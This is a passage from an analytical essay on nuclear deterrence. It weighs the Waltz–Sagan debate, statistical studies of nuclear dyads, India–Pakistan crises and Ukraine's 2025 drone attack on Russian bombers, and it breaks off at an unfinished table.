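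Sagan argued that military training makes preventive war attractive. Officers tend to expect that war will come eventually, prefer to attack on their own terms, and define victory as the enemy's defeat, leaving the aftermath to politicians. In August 1953 General Nathan Twining, the head of the US Air Force, warned the other service chiefs that a "national crisis" would come when the Soviet Union could destroy the United States. He wanted the country to be ready before then for decisions that might involve general war. Project Control, a study at the Air War College in 1953 and 1954, proposed taking over Soviet airspace and threatening massive bombing unless the Kremlin withdrew from eastern Europe and gave up its alliance with China. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, received it enthusiastically. In 1954 Eisenhower heard a briefing on a report by a Joint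 Chiefs study group that favoured deliberately bringing on a war while the Soviet Union still had few thermonuclear weapons.

The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, so the country these officers wanted to attack was in Waltz's second stage. Its small arsenal made them want to attack sooner instead of deterring them.

The advocates of preventive war did not get their way, and Sagan does not claim that they came close. Truman publicly rejected preventive war in 1950 as a weapon of dictators. NSC-68, a major policy paper that year, added that the Soviet Union would probably not surrender and could still overrun most of Eurasia, and that the allies and many Americans would find the attack repugnant. Eisenhower had no moral objection, but in 1954 he asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok starving and without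 a government.

Eisenhower's question supports Waltz's argument that preventive war brings little benefit because the winner has to control what it has conquered. But the recorded reasons for rejecting such a war have less to do with Soviet nuclear retaliation than one would expect from Waltz's theory. They included opinion at home, allies and the Soviet army, which another president might have weighed differently.

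China's early programme is a harder test, because both superpowers considered attacking it. Fuhrmann reports in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that the options put to Kennedy ranged from sending in Taiwanese saboteurs to using tactical nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs thought a conventional attack feasible but advised considering nuclear weapons as well. State Department officials expected China to remain weak and cautious even with a bomb. American officials asked the Soviet Union to take part or at least stand aside, and when it refused, they feared it might retaliate on China's behalf. According to Sagan, this fear was a key reason the United States held back.

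In 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, the Soviet Union prepared to attack Chinese nuclear sites. Its air force went on alert and practised bombing mock-ups of the sites. The Politburo did not approve the attack, at least partly because the United States had put its nuclear forces on alert.

China's own weapons may have helped in 1969, but in both cases the attacker also worried about the other superpower. Threatened states survived in a similar way under the old balance of power, when a third state made attacking them too risky. China's survival is therefore weaker evidence that small nuclear forces deter attack than it first seems. A state with a rudimentary arsenal might have fared worse if its attacker had no other major power to worry about.

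Attacks on countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons have been more common. Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen since 1941, though most came during wars already under way. He finds strikes more likely when the two countries have fought before and when the target is authoritarian. Israel carried out the two attacks that came without warning, on the Osiraq reactor in Iraq in June 1981 and on a Syrian reactor in 2007.

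Waltz wrote just after the Osiraq raid and thought it had made Iraq and other Arab states more determined and more secretive. He was right at least about Iraq's secrecy. When the United States bombed Iraq's nuclear facilities in 1991, some survived partly because the Americans did not know they existed. Israel's raid on Syria fits his argument less well, since Syria bulldozed the ruins and few leaders condemned Israel. A strike can evidently be worthwhile when the whole programme depends on one building.

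These raids also complicate Sagan's diagnosis. Firm civilian control may restrain officers who want a preventive war, but civilians can want one too. Elected civilians led Israel during both raids, and Kennedy worried more about a Chinese bomb than many of his diplomats did.

Each new nuclear state passes through the dangerous period once with each serious rival. If every such passage carried a 2 per cent risk of war, ten would carry about an 18 per cent risk of at least one war. The risk ends for each pair once the period has passed, so it is a stronger argument against the spread of nuclear weapons than against a world in which they have already spread. After the American and Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, an essay from the Council on Foreign Relations suggested that the attack might be the first of a series of nuclear crises, since the most dangerous point comes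 when a country is about to acquire the bomb.

### Building weapons that survive

Waltz thought the second requirement was easy to meet. He wrote, "No state wants delicate forces." To destroy hidden warheads, an attacker would have to know how many there were, where each one was, and that nobody would move or fire them before the attack arrived. Waltz argued that if people readily believe terrorists could hide a bomb, they should believe a government could too. A poor country without long-range missiles could send bombs across a border by truck, or attack a port from a small boat.

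China was again Waltz's main example. A 1979 study cast doubt on whether China could deter the Soviet Union, because China's missiles were unreliable, its 80 bombers were obsolete, and the Soviets had probably located virtually all of these weapons. Waltz thought Soviet leaders would instead conclude that locating virtually all of them was not enough if the rest could destroy Vladivostok, Novosibirsk and Tomsk, and perhaps Moscow.

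Sagan replied that armed forces often do not want the measures that make a deterrent secure. Concrete shelters cost money that could buy aircraft. New ways of basing weapons may need new units, which threaten the existing ones. And an air force that expects to strike first has little reason to care whether its bombers could survive a strike on their bases.

In the mid-1950s America's Strategic Air Command (SAC) planned to send its bombers in a crisis to overseas bases around the Soviet Union, where a surprise attack could easily reach them. Its routines dated from the Second World War, when American long-range bomber bases did not come under attack. Air force rules even required the buildings at each base to stand close together, to save on pipes, roads and utilities. Analysts at RAND, including Wohlstetter, pointed out the danger, but SAC resisted because it feared outside interference and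 embarrassment in Congress. It changed its plans only after the analysts went over its head to senior air force leaders.

The navy was no keener on missile submarines, which later became the safest part of the American arsenal. Its leaders worried that the Polaris missile would take money from traditional programmes, and wanted SAC to pay for it. Even submariners disliked the idea because they thought submarines existed to sink ships. Polaris's supporters inside the navy had to seek support from the Killian Committee, a group of civilian experts. The air force was also slow to develop long-range missiles. In 1956 General Curtis LeMay, SAC's commander, ranked them sixth among its weapons, behind four new aircraft and a cruise missile.

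Concealment can fail for equally mundane reasons. In 1962 Soviet construction crews in Cuba laid out air defence batteries and missile pads in the same patterns they used at home, so American analysts recognised the missile sites from the air. In the early 1970s the Soviet navy sent many unencrypted messages through a cable under the Sea of Okhotsk, and a sign on the beach warned fishermen not to anchor near it. An American submarine crew found and tapped the cable. The United States learned when and where Soviet missile submarines patrolled in the Pacific, and could keep an attack submarine behind each one. The Soviet general staff thought the system was secure until a spy told Moscow about the tap.

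The cable is a real example of the weakness described earlier, in which one intelligence success exposes many hidden weapons at once. Extra submarines in the Pacific would have helped little, because the Americans could read their patrol orders too. But the Soviet Union still had land-based missiles and bombers. A smaller state that relied on a few submarines would have had nothing else to retaliate with, and might not have known it was in danger.

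China tested a bomb in 1964 but, by Sagan's account, had no second-strike force it could rely on until the early 1980s. Technical problems and the Cultural Revolution explain part of the delay, but the officers in charge of China's missiles also asked for more while doing little to protect the ones they had. Better camouflage and cave basing came only after Mao Zedong approved a weapons institute's proposal in 1975.

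For Waltz, the important fact is that nobody attacked China in those years and that the Soviet Union never started a war to exploit the vulnerability of SAC's bases. An attacker's doubts about success can protect even a badly managed force. Sagan's evidence shows that secure forces take longer to build than Waltz assumed and sometimes require pressure from outside the military, but it does not show that new nuclear states will never build them. Some of the cases even suggest that these states might build them sooner if someone outside the armed forces has the authority to question military decisions.

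Another difficulty for Waltz was that the superpowers built far more weapons than he thought deterrence required. He blamed "decades of fuzzy thinking" inside the two governments. Sagan asked why, if fuzzy thinking can make a country build thousands of unnecessary warheads, it could not also make a country build the wrong ones.

### Accidents and unauthorised use

Waltz expected new nuclear states to keep their weapons under control, because a warhead that went off in another country by mistake could bring retaliation. He thought that a state able to build the bomb would have skilled scientists and engineers, and that a small arsenal would be easier to supervise than a large one. He added that the older nuclear powers had all got through a period of crude weapons when relations between them were at their worst.

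Sagan had studied how they got through it in his book *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He built on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems where the parts interact in ways nobody fully understands and events follow one another too fast for anyone to intervene. Nuclear forces on high alert meet both conditions. Sagan added that organisations learn badly from their mistakes, because senior people blame the operators, who then stop reporting what went wrong.

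Sagan gave three examples from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962:

- At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, SAC put nuclear warheads on nine of its ten test missiles. It then launched the tenth over the Pacific in a test scheduled before the crisis. Nobody responsible had considered that the Soviets might know about the warheads and take the launch for an attack.
- At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers rigged their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them without anyone else's help. Altered evidence later kept higher authorities from finding out.
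- On 28 October, the North American air defence command received word that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. When nothing exploded, it discovered that a radar operator had inserted a test tape simulating an attack.

Safety measures can create risks of their own. Strategic Air Command (SAC) worried that if its early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland went silent, it would not know whether an attack had begun or a line had failed. Sensors at the base could detect a nuclear explosion, but SAC also kept a B-52 armed with thermonuclear weapons circling overhead to check on the base. If the bomber had crashed and one of its weapons had exploded, the base would have gone silent and the sensors would have signaled a nuclear blast, which would have looked like confirmation of a Soviet attack.

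None of these incidents led to a nuclear explosion or a launch against an enemy, which an optimist can attribute to the system's margin for error. But the people who ran the system did not know about some of the dangers and did little to remove others, so their success is weak evidence about how the next nuclear state would fare.

Sagan thought new nuclear states would face worse conditions than the superpowers had. Countries that develop weapons secretly have less outside scrutiny and cannot carry out full tests. UN inspectors who examined an Iraqi bomb design after the 1991 Gulf War thought a rifle bullet might set the device off. Neighbours also have very little time to check a warning of attack. The superpowers had hours at first, when bombers were the only threat, and they had years of experience before missile submarines cut the time to less than ten minutes.

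Domestic turmoil adds other risks. Waltz had asked whom the contenders in a civil war would aim nuclear weapons at. Sagan was more worried about fighting around a weapons base, sabotage by unpaid staff, and hasty tests. In 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, Marshal Nie Rongzhen had a missile with a live nuclear warhead fired 800 kilometres across China because he thought the weapons programme needed a public success.

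The need for a nuclear force to survive an attack can also conflict with the need to prevent its unauthorized use. A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike can let local commanders fire on their own. It then no longer depends on a single command post, but more people can start a war by mistake. During the Gulf War, Saddam Hussein gave senior officers authority to fire chemical and biological weapons at Israel if they believed that a nuclear weapon had hit Baghdad. When American aircraft blew up an ammunition bunker near Basra in January 1991, the explosion was so large that both the Soviets and the Israelis asked Washington whether it was nuclear, but an Iraqi officer who had lost contact with Baghdad might have had no one to ask.

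The risk of an accident lasts as long as the weapons exist. Suppose each arsenal had a 0.1 per cent chance per year of causing an accidental nuclear explosion or war. Nine arsenals would then have a 36 per cent chance of at least one in fifty years, and Waltz's eighteen would have a 59 per cent chance. The 0.1 per cent figure is invented, but it is consistent with the record. The nuclear states have accumulated roughly 500 arsenal-years, and at that rate they would have had a 61 per cent chance of avoiding any such accident.

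However, the size and readiness of arsenals probably matter more than whether one more state has nuclear weapons. Most of Sagan's own cases come from arsenals of thousands of weapons on high alert. He concluded that new nuclear states should not copy the superpowers, and that the United States and Russia should become more like some of the new states, with few weapons, components stored separately and civilians in charge of the warheads. This is close to Waltz's preference for small forces. It is less certain that such a force could survive a surprise attack, since someone would have to assemble the weapons afterwards.

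Waltz's fallback argument was that an accident or a limited attack would not grow into a general war. If deterrence failed, he expected "a few judiciously delivered warheads" to sober everyone up. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review of the debate's second edition in The National Interest, counters by citing Eisenhower, who said privately that once a nuclear exchange with the Soviet Union began, the United States could not stop until it had finished off the enemy. Waltz offered no evidence that a president who talked like this would act differently in an actual exchange, though he could argue that one might.

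### What the two men changed, and what they kept

The book appeared in 1995, and two later editions added chapters on India and Pakistan, then on Iraq, North Korea and Iran. Both authors kept their main positions, and Waltz made his stronger. In the second edition he argued that small conventional forces are equivalent to large ones, because nobody can use large forces against a nuclear state. This is hard to reconcile with his 1981 paper, in which Britain and France still needed American protection partly because their conventional forces were weak. He also wrote there that most of what states do falls far short of threatening anyone's territory, and that nuclear weapons are of little use for such actions.

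Waltz also opposed missile defences, which he thought more dangerous than the slow spread of nuclear weapons, though he took comfort in believing that the defences would not work. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), remarked that Waltz seemed to apply Murphy's Law only to missile defence. Krepon considered the debate unfair, because Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time. That is true of the claim that nuclear states will never fight a nuclear war. But Waltz's broader claim compares a world with more nuclear states to one with fewer, so a fair test would also have to count the conventional wars that nuclear weapons prevented.

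Sagan's main addition was that if an unstable state acquired nuclear weapons, terrorists might steal or buy one, and nobody can deter a group that has no territory to retaliate against. Waltz answered that terrorists cannot occupy a country or destroy the fabric of its society, but this does not address the risk that they might destroy a city. If warheads are as easy for soldiers to hide and move as Waltz argued, thieves could also hide and move them easily, which makes the problem worse.

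By the end of their debate, Sagan granted that nuclear weapons had deterred. In *Sagan Responds*, he called them "a dangerous deterrent" and said that living with them had once been a perilous necessity. He would even have kept an American arsenal if the country faced another Hitler. But he argued that nuclear states do sometimes fight each other, citing India and Pakistan in 1999. Waltz later argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the Middle East might be safer if Iran had the bomb. Israel's prime minister denounced the idea at the United Nations, but Waltz stuck to it, as Merry recalls in *A TNI Classic*.

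### If the organisations worked perfectly

A review in The National Interest found Sagan's position odd because, if his objection is that armed forces manage nuclear weapons badly, he seems to have no objection to a world of many nuclear states that manage them well. The review objects even to that world.

Waltz usually imagined an attacker who weighs the consequences of starting a war and decides against it. But many wars begin when each side expects the other to back down. In 1939, Hitler and the British government each wanted the other to back down over Poland. If both countries had had nuclear weapons, it is not obvious which one deterrence would have stopped. A leader who concluded from Waltz that nuclear states always back down would have a reason to push harder, and if his opponent concluded the same, neither would expect to have to yield.

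The economist Thomas Schelling called such confrontations contests in risk-taking. When military strength no longer decides who gives way, the side that seems more willing to risk nuclear war has the advantage. According to the review, Soviet policy hardened after the Soviet Union broke the American nuclear monopoly in 1949, although Waltz would have expected more caution. If the 1962 crisis had lasted, the United States would probably have invaded Cuba, even though its government believed some of the Soviet missiles there would be ready to fire by then.

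This limits what a secure nuclear force can do for a state without partners. Such a force can make conquest look suicidal, and Sagan's evidence gives little reason to doubt this if the force is well run. But when neither side regards a dispute as conquest, the force cannot determine who yields, and every new nuclear state brings its own disputes.

Whether another nuclear state would make things better or worse therefore depends on what it would do without the bomb. Waltz made his best case for countries that face a stronger or nuclear-armed enemy, have nobody to protect them, and would otherwise run a ruinous conventional arms race. He accepted that South Korea was different because many of its officials believed they would lose more in American support than they would gain from a bomb. He thought a security guarantee, preferably backed by American troops, was the strongest way to persuade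 a country to do without nuclear weapons, but he doubted that the United States would want to give many such guarantees.

The number of nuclear states thus depends partly on how many other countries the great powers are willing to protect. Cuéllar, Moniz and O'Sullivan write in *Preventing an era of nuclear anarchy* that several global trends are reviving the possibility of more nuclear-armed states. If a protected country loses confidence in its guarantee and starts to build its own bomb, it may have no reliable protection until its new force is secure.

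## Does the nuclear record support the argument?

No two great powers have fought a war against each other since American and Chinese troops fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953. Secure nuclear retaliation could explain this, but so could bipolarity, at least until 1991, the memory of two world wars, or the fact that the two strongest states of 1945 were fairly content with what they had won. Europe's great powers also kept the peace with one another from 1815 to 1853 and from 1871 to 1914, without nuclear weapons. The peace since 1953 could also be luck, because if great-power wars broke out at random about once every forty years, roughly one in six of the gaps between them would last 73 years or longer.

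Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist who studies the statistics of war, argues in Nautilus' *Here's Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile* that there is no firm statistical basis for expecting the postwar peace to last. In a 2018 paper he calculated that it would have to continue for another 100 to 140 years before it stood out from the earlier pattern of wars. The absence of nuclear war does not prove that the peace will last either. Steward (2017), in *Assessing the Uncertainty of Nuclear Deterrence*, pointed out that the record is consistent with an average of one nuclear war a century. If the annual risk were 1 per cent, the world would have had a 46 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war in the 77 years since the first Soviet test.

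The end of the Cold War helps a little to separate the explanations. Peace among the great powers has continued for 35 years since bipolarity ended, so it evidently did not require two equal powers. But for much of that time the United States had no equal, which may itself have discouraged challengers.

### Counting pairs of states

The long peace is only one case, so researchers get more by treating each pair of states in each year as a separate observation. They then compare how often pairs fight when both states, only one or neither has nuclear weapons.

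Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that war between two states was more likely when only one had nuclear weapons and far less likely when both did. Nuclear pairs also took more risks in lesser disputes, as Snyder's stability-instability paradox implies. According to Steward, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Rauchhaus's estimate was that non-nuclear pairs were between 893,000 and 8,531,000 times more likely to go to war than nuclear pairs.

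No historical process could plausibly produce such a number. It came from a statistical problem called separation. Rauchhaus's data contained no war between two nuclear states. When one group has no wars, a standard regression on the odds of war has no best estimate, because a larger deterrent effect always fits the absence of wars slightly better. The software eventually stops at some huge figure. In *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation*, Bell and Miller (2013) concluded that a computational error had inflated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million.

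Their full reanalysis used Firth's method, which penalises extreme estimates. In a simple comparison of two groups, this amounts to adding half a case to each cell of the table. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, count 1,115 pair-years for nuclear pairs between 1954 and 2010, and 513,622 for pairs without nuclear weapons. Suppose the nuclear pairs had no wars and the others had 100. In the raw data, the odds of war for a nuclear pair would be zero. Under Firth's method, they would be about 2.3 times the odds for the other pairs, with an approximate 95 per cent interval from one-seventh to 37 times. A count of zero wars is therefore compatible with nuclear weapons preventing most wars or causing many.

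Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars, nor significantly more or less belligerent at lower levels. This does not show that nuclear weapons have no effect. Even 1,115 pair-years without a war would not rule out a true rate of one war per 370 pair-years. Nine nuclear states form 36 pairs, so at that rate two of them would go to war about once a decade.

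Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict, though not more war, between pairs of states in which only one had nuclear weapons. They thought states widen their interests once they have the bomb. Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, showed that the evidence that nuclear weapons embolden states depended heavily on including every pair of states in the world and pooling them. The evidence that nuclear weapons deter attack held up better.

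Cause and effect can also run the other way, because countries with dangerous enemies are the most likely to build a bomb. Nuclear states would therefore probably fight more than others even if the weapons changed nothing. In *Bargaining, Nuclear Proliferation, and Interstate Disputes*, Gartzke and Jo (2009) tried to correct for this with instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a country gets the bomb but do not otherwise affect whether it fights. They found that nuclear weapons raised a country's diplomatic status but did not much change whether it fought. The coefficient for recognition by other countries was 0.168, with a standard error of 0.033, and a later team reproduced this figure exactly from Gartzke and Jo's data. The choice of instruments is the weak point, because an industry that can build a bomb can usually also build tanks, which could affect whether the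 country fights.

Bailo and Goldsmith objected to the comparison because most of the 13,813 non-nuclear pairs are like Tanzania and Turkey, which have nothing to fight about, and 25 of the 44 nuclear pairs had no conflict either. They instead compared each of three nuclear rivalries with a "synthetic" counterpart, a weighted blend of other rivalries that had followed a similar path before both states in the real pair had the bomb. If nuclear weapons encourage smaller conflicts, the real pair should afterwards become more violent than the blend.

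| Rivalry | Both nuclear from | Main ingredients of the blend | Conflict afterwards, compared with the blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 1990 | Egypt–Israel 57%, Greece–Turkey 32%, Nicaragua–Costa Rica 11% | Clearly higher |
| China–India | 1988 | Nicaragua–Costa Rica 53%, Greece–Turkey 35%, Honduras–El Salvador 12% | About the same |
| North Korea–United States | 2006 | Israel–Saudi Arabia 35%, Greece–Turkey 29%, Yugoslavia–Turkey 18%, China–Thailand 17% | Lower, over only four years |

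Only India and Pakistan fit the paradox, and even that result needs some caution. Egypt and Israel, which make up more than half of the blend, signed a peace treaty in 1979, eleven years before the comparison begins. The conflict scale also gives its top score for deaths to any war that kills 1,000 or more of a country's soldiers, so Kargil scores the same on deaths as the far bloodier war of 1971. The rise after 1990 reflects how often India and Pakistan fought more than how deadly the fighting was.

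Some of the violence may have shifted to forms that these datasets do not measure. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added a measure of indirect conflict and found that nuclear pairs were significantly more likely to engage in it. This could explain why earlier results were so mixed, and it is roughly what one would expect if the threat of retaliation makes open war too dangerous but does not end the rivalry.

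### India and Pakistan

Both sides of the debate cite India and Pakistan more than any other pair. The two countries share a border, have fought repeatedly over Kashmir, and had a serious nuclear crisis before either had openly declared an arsenal. In late 1986 the Indian army began an exercise called Brasstacks near the border, with about 250,000 troops and 1,500 tanks. Sagan (2001), in *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*, cites Indian officers who believed that the army chief, General Sundarji, designed it to provoke a Pakistani response that would give India an excuse to destroy Pakistan's nuclear programme. In January 1987 Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi discussed striking first. Sundarji promised to protect India's cities but could not say how, and an adviser who argued that there was too much to lose prevailed.

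India tested five nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan claimed six tests by the end of the month. That year Devin Hagerty, an optimist about nuclear weapons in South Asia, wrote that international relations had no more "ironclad" law than that nuclear states do not fight wars with each other. Pakistan's army was soon planning an operation that led to a war between the two nuclear states. Its soldiers occupied mountain posts near Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. India discovered them in May 1999 and spent almost two months driving them out with infantry assaults and air strikes. The fighting killed more than 1,000 soldiers.

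Optimists cite India's restraint in the 1999 Kargil conflict. Indian forces had crossed into Pakistani territory in 1965 and 1971, but in 1999, according to CISAC's *Conditional restraint*, the cabinet forbade them to cross the Line of Control. In an article on the conflict, Gerchicoff calls nuclear deterrence the most compelling explanation for the lack of a full-scale war. V. P. Malik, India's army chief at the time, gave a different reason, that the government wanted international support. Sumit Ganguly, a scholar of the region, found this implausible because the public was angry, an election was coming, and the government had few qualms about using force. Bailo and Goldsmith, who present both accounts, doubt that the evidence can decide between them.

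India's restraint also had limits. Prime Minister Vajpayee told the American government that he might have to order attacks into Pakistan, and American satellites detected India preparing tanks and heavy artillery in Rajasthan. He never had to give the order, because India was recapturing the peaks without it and Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, agreed in Washington to withdraw. Nobody knows what the cabinet would have done if Indian soldiers had been losing.

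Sagan, a pessimist, argues that Pakistan started the operation because its generals believed the nuclear balance let them act in Kashmir with impunity. At the height of the fighting, army leaders insisted that there was no chance of a full-scale war, while Sharif feared that India was preparing one. Yet Pakistan had sent fighters across the line in 1965, long before it had a bomb, and War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* rejects the usual reading of Kargil. Sagan's evidence about whether nuclear forces would survive an attack is harder to dismiss. Pakistani road crews gave away the location of missiles at the Sargodha base by building unusually wide turns outside the special garages that housed them.

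Afterwards each country drew a lesson that suited it. Indian officials concluded that threats of escalation had forced Pakistan to retreat. Pakistan's new military government claimed that Sharif had lost his nerve. If each side believed the other would yield to a firmer opponent, the next crisis was likely to escalate further.

Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* credits nuclear deterrence with helping to prevent full-scale war between India and Pakistan since 1998, but also describes increasingly intense Indian military action in 2016, 2019 and 2025. In 2016 Indian soldiers raided across the Line of Control. In 2019 Indian aircraft bombed a target in Pakistan proper. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir in April 2025, India fired missiles at sites including some in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. Over four days in May the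 two countries fought in the air and attacked each other's military bases, and India struck an airfield next to the city where Pakistan's army has its headquarters.

An optimist can say that the 2025 fighting ended after four days and killed far fewer people than Kargil, let alone the war of 1971, after which Bangladesh became independent and took half of Pakistan's population with it. A pessimist can answer that a limit the Indian cabinet treated as fixed in 1999 had disappeared by 2025. These claims are compatible. The threat of retaliation seems to have ruled out the conquest of Pakistan, but both governments have had to learn by trial and error how much violence they could use short of that.

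The United States also helped broker the 2025 ceasefire in South Asia, as it had helped end earlier crises there, and China claims to have helped too. Fear of nuclear war brought these outside powers in as mediators, whereas in Kaplan's system they would have joined one side to preserve the balance. A government that expects mediation may be more willing to start a conflict it cannot end alone.

### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

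On 1 June 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, attacked part of Russia's nuclear force. Its agents had hidden short-range drones in cargo trucks near several air bases, one as far away as the Amur region on the Chinese border, and launched the drones remotely over Russia's mobile phone network. According to Ukrainian assessments, the attack destroyed at least ten strategic bombers and damaged 41 aircraft, some of them used for nuclear command and control. Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms-control negotiator, opens her Foreign Affairs article *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* with this attack.

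Russia said in 2024 that an attack on its strategic forces could provoke a nuclear response. When such an attack came, Russia replied with about 400 drones and 40 missiles against Kyiv, all conventional, and Gottemoeller notes that it did not renew its nuclear threats. She also cites Iran's missile attacks on Israel, including one in March 2026 on the reactor at Dimona that makes Israel's plutonium. She concludes that nuclear deterrence "is not working".

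Earlier attacks on nuclear states were easier for Waltz to explain because he had limited his claim to territory that clearly belongs to the nuclear state. The Russian bases were on such territory, but the targets of the earlier attacks were not. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973 to recover occupied land, and in 1982 Argentina seized remote British-held islands that both countries claimed.

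Ukraine's decision to attack the bombers is not very puzzling, though, given what it stood to gain and lose. Russia had already invaded, so holding back would not have brought peace, and destroying the bombers reduced the number of missiles falling on Ukrainian cities. Only a substantial chance of a nuclear reply could have made the attack not worth the risk. That chance was small because Russia still had its land-based missiles and submarines, and losing some bombers did not threaten its existence. A nuclear strike would also have badly damaged its foreign relations. Gottemoeller thinks that Putin came close to using tactical nuclear weapons earlier in the war and that his own officers and pressure from China and India helped to stop him.

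In *Tempting Fate*, Avey (2019) studies why weaker states confront nuclear opponents. These states keep the conflict limited, rely on the norm against nuclear use, and seek outside support. Ukraine did all three. Seeking outside support is a form of balancing, and it worked against Russia, which has thousands of warheads.

The attack therefore shows that a nuclear arsenal may not protect even itself from limited conventional strikes, but not that a state could safely try to disarm Russia or march on Moscow. Russia has avoided attacking NATO territory, and NATO countries have increased their aid in careful steps. Gottemoeller accepts that this restraint shows deterrence still working. *The restraining effect of nuclear deterrence* (D'Ambruoso, 2023) makes it central to a defence of the theory, and finds a similar gap between rhetoric and conduct in Korea.

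### Why did the nuclear powers keep competing?

Wars that did not happen are hard to interpret, but the substitution argument can also be tested against how states ordinarily behave. If retaliation has replaced balancing, a state with a secure nuclear force should stop worrying about its relative strength. It should not try to match or target its rival's warheads, and it should care much less about allies.

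The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the fullest version of this reasoning in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). He argued that once each side can destroy the other whatever happens in battle, military superiority no longer brings political advantage. He expected peace between the superpowers, few serious crises, and a status quo that was easy to defend. He thought neither government could end their mutual vulnerability by adopting a different strategy.

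The superpowers did keep the peace, but they acted as if numbers still mattered. The American stockpile reached about 31,000 warheads in 1967, and the Soviet one about 40,000 in 1986. Both countries paid for accurate missiles that were useful mainly against the other's missile silos. In the late 1980s the United States still kept roughly 300,000 troops in Europe, and NATO has since doubled from 16 members to 32. Avey (2023), reviewing several recent critiques of Jervis's theory, cites Pentagon reports that China's arsenal grew from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 400 warheads in 2022.

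Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020) that this competition was sensible. A force that can survive an attack is hard to build, and a rival's new technology, especially better sensors and accuracy, may make it vulnerable again. Governments also disagree about how much retaliation is enough to deter. A state that fears a conventional invasion may want far more than the few surviving warheads that would deter a nuclear attack. On this view, states keep balancing because they can never be sure that they no longer need to.

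The strongest support comes from the history of missile submarines. These are supposed to be the safest part of any arsenal, but the first modern Soviet ones were noisy. The United States listened for them with lines of microphones on the ocean floor and sent attack submarines to follow them. In 1969 one American boat, the USS *Lapon*, trailed a Soviet missile submarine for 47 days. The American tap on a Soviet cable in the Sea of Okhotsk later made this easier. When a spy, John Walker, helped the Soviets understand how exposed their submarines were, they built quieter ones and gave them missiles with enough range to fire from guarded home waters. In 1986 the US Navy announced that it would hunt them there in a war.

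Austin Long and Brendan Green concluded in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that American counterforce was more capable than most theorists had assumed. In *The MAD Who Wasn't There* (2017), they argued that Soviet leaders late in the Cold War doubted whether they could keep a secure force indefinitely. If so, the Soviet government was not convinced that MAD existed, even though MAD is supposed to explain its behaviour.

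Defenders of the nuclear revolution reply that the competition was irrational but harmless. Jervis had already attacked American plans for fighting a nuclear war in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984), and Waltz blamed muddled thinking for the size of the arsenals. Neither thought that a president would risk American cities by relying on those plans. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose ten Soviet missile submarines were at sea, each trailed by an American submarine, and each American captain had an independent 90 per cent chance of sinking his target before it fired. At least one Soviet submarine would still escape 65 per cent of the time, probably with sixteen missiles aboard, and hundreds of land-based missiles would also remain.

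There is some evidence that extra warheads gave states little extra influence. Higgins et al., in *Survivability not Superiority*, re-examined data that seemed to show that states with larger arsenals win crises. That result depended heavily on how the cases were coded, whereas an assured second strike was consistently associated with winning, though they warn that the dataset is very small. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, count only ten nuclear threats since 1945 that demanded a change in the status quo, and argue that having more weapons does not matter when both sides have large, survivable forces.

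Calling leaders who keep arms racing irrational defends the advice Jervis and Waltz gave to governments better than it defends their account of what governments do. If leaders who follow the theory confirm it and leaders who ignore it are dismissed as irrational, arms racing can never count as evidence against it. Waltz could answer that a secure state can waste money on weapons because no rival will punish it for doing so. But that security also removes the pressure to stop, so the theory gives no reason to expect the competition to fade.

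Calling the American advantage at sea "harmless" is also too generous. A state's decision to attack depends partly on how likely it thinks the other side is to strike first. American planners may never have intended to use their advantage, but Soviet leaders could not know that. They built a system called Perimeter to get launch orders through even if an American strike killed the leadership. If they had instead decided to fire at the first warning, the American counterforce programme could have made an accidental war more likely, even if nobody meant to use it.

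Alliances are even harder to dismiss as a mistake. Ukraine has fought a nuclear power for years with weapons from other countries. Pakistan has nuclear warheads that could threaten Indian cities, but it needed other weapons to shoot down Indian planes, and it entered the fighting of May 2025 with Chinese-made fighter aircraft.

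## Does mutual deterrence still hold among three or more nuclear powers?

In theory, a secure ability to retaliate protects a state equally well whether there are two nuclear powers, three or nine. But most of the evidence comes from a time when two states owned nearly all the warheads. That evidence is also consistent with the more modest claim that two nuclear powers are enough for a stable balance and a third might upset it.

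In *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century*, Cimbala (2017) argues that realists cannot simply extend the case for nuclear deterrence from two powers to many, because they also hold that multipolar systems, especially unbalanced ones, are more prone to war. But Waltz feared a system of many powers largely because leaders misjudge the strength and unity of rival coalitions, and a secure ability to retaliate is supposed to make such mistakes matter less. The case for deterrence therefore fails among three or more powers only if some other danger grows with their number.

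### How the dangers multiply

With n powers, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could fight. The table assumes that each pair has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of nuclear war every year. The last column counts the ways one state could attack a second and a third could get the blame.

| Nuclear powers | Pairs | Chance of at least one nuclear war in 50 years | Ways to blame the wrong state |
|---|---|---|---|
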